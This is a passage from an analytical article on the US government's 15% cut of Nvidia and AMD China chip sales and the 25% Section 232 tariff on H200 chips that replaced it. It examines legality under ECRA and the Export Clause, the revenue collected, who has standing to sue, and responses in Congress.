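Cato's writers disliked the payment, and so did some people who disagree with them about nearly everything else in export policy. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, objected to giving the government an incentive to license technology that would improve Chinese AI. In December 2026 he was calling for stronger controls. Matt Pottinger, an architect of China policy in Trump's first term, signed an open letter calling the return of H20 sales "a strategic misstep", but he and his co-signers wrote it before the 15% became public, so they were objecting to the sales.

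Cato's staff argued that existing controls had already pushed China to develop capable substitutes, which weakened the case for the controls. Lincicome accepts that protecting national security is a proper job for government but wants export controls only on the most serious items.

Keeping the licenses but dropping the 15% share would have resolved Cato's main complaint but not Pottinger's. Pottinger would have been satisfied if the government had restored the April ban, which Cato's trade scholars considered poorly justified. Liza Tobin, a former China director on the National Security Council, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the government was putting security restrictions "up for sale". Cato's staff used almost the same words, but they also doubted that the H20 had ever been a serious threat. If they are right, the government was charging for permission to conduct a harmless trade,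 which is closer to extortion than to selling national security.

### Lincicome's remedies

Lincicome wants the government to end the Nvidia and AMD revenue-sharing arrangements, give up the U.S. Steel golden share, sell its corporate stakes immediately and drop its plans for official "national champions". To curb personal enrichment, he asks Congress to tighten the limits on investments by senior officials, their families and their former firms, and to require much more disclosure of those that remain legal.

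He considers these steps incomplete because companies will keep seeking favors as long as officials have so many to give. In the longer term, he wants to reduce the government's influence over the economy, with fewer export controls and objective rules that leave little room for special deals. Pottinger and Moolenaar would presumably oppose having fewer export controls, though a strict ban with no exceptions would also limit such deals.

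Selling the corporate stakes would be harder than ending the revenue-sharing arrangements. In August 2026 Lincicome himself predicted that private investors would abandon the companies if the government sold, and he asked Congress to set firm terms for divestment. Ending the revenue-sharing arrangements doesn't carry that risk, because the government has no shares to sell and would only have to stop asking for the money.

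## What replaced the 15% deal, how much was paid, and can anyone sue?

Nvidia "didn't pay any 15 percent", its general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified under oath on December 2, 2026, in a closed interview with the leaders of two House committees. CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview* reports that they released the 183-page transcript five days later. In the passages Gooding quotes, Teter also says the administration had expressed "an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay 15% on the H20. He objected that "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", and said Nvidia shipped only a few of the chips.

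Teter cited ECRA's ban on license fees and the constitutional ban on export taxes, the same legal reasons Cato's writers had published in August 2025. He had an obvious interest in showing that Nvidia followed the law, since the committees were investigating its export compliance. The White House had also sent his lawyers an instruction about executive privilege, but he said he hadn't read it and that it didn't limit his answers. Still, a false claim about payments to the government would be risky, because the government would know whether it had received the money.

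He spoke only for Nvidia. AMD had agreed to the same rate, and nothing in his testimony shows whether it paid.

Nvidia said in August 2025 that it follows the rules the government sets. If Teter is right, no rule required the payment, so Nvidia received the licenses without paying the 15%. The demand might still have violated ECRA, which forbids charging a fee as well as collecting one, but Nvidia has no payment to recover in court.

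### How the 25% tariff works

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China if the government got 25%. He didn't specify 25% of what. He said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. Cameron reports that Huang told lawmakers he had proposed 15%, the old H20 rate, before accepting 25%.

The administration wrote rules this time. The newsletter The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, reports that officials devised the tariff after Teter warned that direct payments had no legal basis. It cites Representative Meeks for Teter's account of the negotiations. The sequence is plausible, but it doesn't prove that officials devised the tariff because of his warning.

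On January 14, 2026, Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, which put a 25% import duty on certain advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. BIS issued its new licensing rule the next day. Together, they work like this:

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Nvidia applies for an export license to sell them to a Chinese buyer, and BIS considers the application case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse.
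2. The chips travel to the United States, because the BIS rule requires an independent laboratory there to check that they don't exceed the permitted performance.
3. The importer pays 25% of their value when they enter the country.
4. If the chips pass the test and BIS has approved the sale, they go on to China.

The duty on $10 million worth of chips is $2.5 million. No duty would apply to an identical shipment bound for an American data center. The proclamation also exempts chips for repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector, and it lets the commerce secretary exempt other domestic uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain. The Congressional Research Service couldn't tell whether the tariff would apply to any chip that stayed in the United States.

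The testing requirement makes the tariff collectible by bringing the chips through US customs. Without it, Nvidia could ship them straight from Taiwan to China. The laboratory does check something relevant to security, but the Congressional Research Service cites reporting that the detour through the US is widely understood to exist so the government can collect its 25%.

### How much has the government collected?

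Lincicome estimates that the 25% tariff brought in as much as $333 million through September 2026, which he calls "neither chump change nor a fiscal gamechanger." He compared federal estimates of the duties paid on the relevant chips with US re-exports of the same products to China, Hong Kong and Macau. This method is sensible because, given the exemptions, most chips subject to the duty should soon leave for China. The estimate covers only the tariff.

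At a 25% rate, $333 million in duties implies about $1.33 billion of imported chips. The August 2025 forecasts had implied that the government would receive between $3.75 billion and $7.5 billion. The tariff has raised less than a tenth of the lower figure, despite its higher rate. The comparison is rough because the forecasts concerned weaker chips and didn't cover the same months.

Licenses aren't the main constraint on H200 sales. By November 2026, House records showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. At an illustrative import price of $25,000 per chip, $1.33 billion would cover about 53,000. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) describes actual H200 sales as minimal and explains that both Washington and Beijing control the flow. Huang told lawmakers that the Chinese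 market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

His testimony also suggests why Nvidia accepted the tariff after refusing the 15%. According to BigGo Finance, he called the demand for a share unusual but said Nvidia would comply with a rule that went through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry. When lawmakers asked about the more advanced Blackwell chips, which Nvidia wasn't licensed to sell to China, he said Nvidia would "of course comply" with the same 25% fee.

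### Does Section 232 allow this tariff?

The tariff fixes the worst legal defect of the 15% deal, which was that no law authorized it. Section 232 gives the president power over imports, and the Supreme Court recognized in 1976 that this power includes charging license fees. The separation-of-powers objection is therefore much weaker than it was in August 2025, because opponents now have to show that Trump misused a statute rather than that he acted without one.

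Challengers would have good arguments. Section 232 is for adjusting imports, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the tariff may fall outside it if the aim is to charge for sales to China rather than to reduce imports. The proclamation says that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips to meet its own demand. But as Dong points out, it exempts virtually all the chips imported to meet that demand, so the duty falls on chips that enter the United States only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law allows.

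The timing also looks bad, because Trump announced the 15% deal about four months before the commerce secretary finished the semiconductor investigation that is supposed to justify the tariff. The secretary's report was still not public in March 2026.

The government can answer that the tariff might apply to some chips imported for American use, since the exemptions may not cover all of them. It can also say that a company could avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States, which would serve the stated goal of building domestic capacity. The second answer is more convincing, though it would be stronger if the tariff also applied to the chips Americans use. Courts have traditionally given presidents some deference under Section 232, but a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, may have reduced it.

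In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies, doesn't authorize tariffs. Trump had used that law for the broad tariffs that Somin was helping small businesses fight. The 25% chip tariff rests instead on Section 232, which the Court said does authorize duties, unlike the emergency law. The ruling therefore helps the government show that Section 232 tariffs are possible in general, but it doesn't decide whether the president may put one on chips that are only passing through. It also means the government couldn't now defend the 15% deal by claiming the emergency law authorized it.

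### Is the tariff a license fee or an export tax?

ECRA's fee ban is harder to apply to the 25% tariff than to the 15% deal. The BIS rule doesn't mention the tariff, which the importer pays at the border under a different law. The government can say that BIS charges nothing for the license. Its supporters could add that the tariff wouldn't apply to chips made in the United States, even if the seller needed a license to export them.

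Dong calls this separation "formal, not functional" and argues that the government has only moved where it collects the fee. The ban's phrase "in connection with" supports her, since the Congressional Research Service reads it as arguably broad enough to stop the government from using a second statute to charge for a license. The proclamation and the BIS rule also came a day apart and carried out the same announcement. Her argument is strong, but a judge would have to treat two official acts as one to accept it, which was not necessary for the 15% deal.

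Somin's Export Clause argument, by contrast, is stronger for the H200s than for the H20s. The H20s probably went straight from Taiwan to China, but every H200 that follows the BIS rule is shipped to China from the United States.

The tariff has also given the government a new defense, because importers owe it when the chips enter the United States, before any export takes place. A chip made in Arizona and sold to China wouldn't be subject to it. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might therefore find that the tariff isn't a tax on exports.

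Dong relies on the 1915 marine insurance case, where the tax didn't fall on the exported goods either. She argues that if the chips enter the country only to be exported, a tax on their entry is a tax on their export. The Congressional Research Service is uncertain how a court would rule, but its analysis gives her considerable support. It points out that the chips probably wouldn't enter the United States without the testing rule, so a court could regard them as already on their way abroad when the duty falls due.

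Dong's reading seems better if the tariff almost never applies to chips that stay in the country. The best evidence against her would be import figures showing that many American buyers had paid it. Packard's comparison with an ordinary income tax doesn't help the government much, because a tariff with these exemptions is not general in practice. Calling the tariff a user fee doesn't help much either, because the proclamation sets it as a percentage of the chips' value and the administration hasn't claimed that it pays for a service.

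### Who has standing?

A federal court can consider these arguments only if someone has standing, which requires an injury that the challenged act caused and that a court can remedy. In the article the Cato Institute republished, Somin doubted that anyone would sue soon. He thought Nvidia and AMD, the obvious plaintiffs, would rather accept the terms than risk another ban or other retaliation. He mentioned competitors, state governments and companies facing similar charges in the future as other possible plaintiffs, but predicted that Trump would probably get away with it.

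The tariff improves an importer's legal position, because the importer has paid money that a court could order the government to return. But it doesn't give a chip company a better reason to sue. The Congressional Research Service warns that if a court struck down the 25% tariff, the government could refuse the licenses. The company would then recover the duty on its past sales but lose future sales.

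Dong, a former litigator who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, thinks a much wider range of plaintiffs could sue. The plaintiffs she lists fall into two groups with very different cases.

Most of the companies on the list suffer because the licenses send more chips to China. Huawei and Cambricon face a stronger competitor in their home market. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle could lose Chinese customers who now rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Chinese developers who would get better hardware. American chip buyers could face higher prices or longer waits. Apple and Qualcomm need TSMC factory capacity that H200 production might use up.

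To win, these companies would have to show that the payment caused the licenses. Dong relies on Trump's remarks, which suggest that he wouldn't have approved the sales without a cut. Teter's testimony, given ten months after Dong's article, badly damages that argument for the H20, because the government issued licenses and Nvidia shipped some chips without ever paying the 15%. Her argument is stronger for the H200, where Trump announced the permission and the price together and BIS made it practically impossible to ship without paying. Even there, a judge would have to predict what the administration would do if it lost. If it dropped the tariff and kept approving sales, Huawei and OpenAI would be no better off.

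The charge itself harms the remaining potential plaintiffs, so they avoid that problem. Chinese buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent may pay more for their chips, and the Supreme Court has let customers challenge a tax on their supplier. But Dong considers it highly unlikely that they would sue, because they would gladly pay extra for the chips.

States are more promising potential plaintiffs. Most states tax a company's net income in proportion to the share of its sales made in the state. Suppose Nvidia absorbed the whole $333 million, and a state taxed corporate income at 10% and accounted for 10% of Nvidia's sales (both percentages are invented). The income the state could tax would fall by $33.3 million, and it would lose $3.33 million in revenue. The state would have to show that Nvidia, not its customers, bore the cost and that its own tax law worked this way, but it wouldn't have to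 prove anything about why BIS granted the licenses.

Even a plaintiff with standing would face limits on what courts can review, because ECRA blocks the usual kind of lawsuit against a federal agency's decisions. Dong argues that judges can still step in when BIS breaks a clear statutory command, and that the fee ban is one. She says two earlier challenges to BIS failed because the plaintiffs couldn't point to such a command. The government would reply that BIS doesn't collect the tariff. Constitutional claims, including one under the Export Clause, would remain open.

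Dong argues persuasively that some plaintiffs, especially a state, could get into court. Somin mainly doubted that the people with the best claims would want to sue, and the companies' behavior has supported him.

### The shareholder suit and Congress

In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware state court for access to its records. They claimed that ECRA forbids the government from requiring payments for an export license. The records could show what Nvidia's directors knew about the legal risk, but winning the suit wouldn't cancel the tariff.

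The congressional inquiry closest to Cato's complaint comes from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the committees that write tax and tariff law. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on November 12, they told Lutnick they were beginning an investigation and asked him to preserve records on the Section 232 investigation, Nvidia's license applications and the department's contacts with the company. They describe the tariff as an apparent attempt to disguise an unconstitutional export tax as a national security measure. They also object that Trump used a law meant to protect the country from dangerous imports to help China obtain advanced chips.

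The records they want preserved include the semiconductor report that the secretary allegedly sent to Trump on December 22, 2025. It could show whether Commerce officials ever considered China-bound chips an import threat, which matters for the Section 232 argument. As members of the minority, Wyden and Neal could ask for records but couldn't issue a subpoena on their own. That may change in the House. ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026) reports that Democratic Representative Jim Himes will lead the House Intelligence Committee when his party takes control in the new Congress.

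The two House committees that interviewed Huang and Teter have focused on other questions. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), the Republican chairmen ask whether Nvidia had basic systems for complying with export controls and whether Huang had the company act improperly on behalf of Megaspeed. They call for further investigation and stronger controls, but their statement doesn't mention the 15% or the tariff. Meeks wants documents and testimony from Nvidia's board and senior administration officials, which could reveal more about how Trump set the price.

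One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally bar export licenses for certain chips to China and other "countries of concern" unless Congress approved each license by passing a joint resolution. The president could then no longer sell that permission on his own, but the bill would also impose the kind of broad restriction that Cato's trade scholars dislike. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Congress could instead rewrite Section 232 or ECRA to forbid or authorize charges like the 25% tariff. Authorizing them would answer the statutory objections, but Congress can't authorize a tax that the Export Clause forbids.
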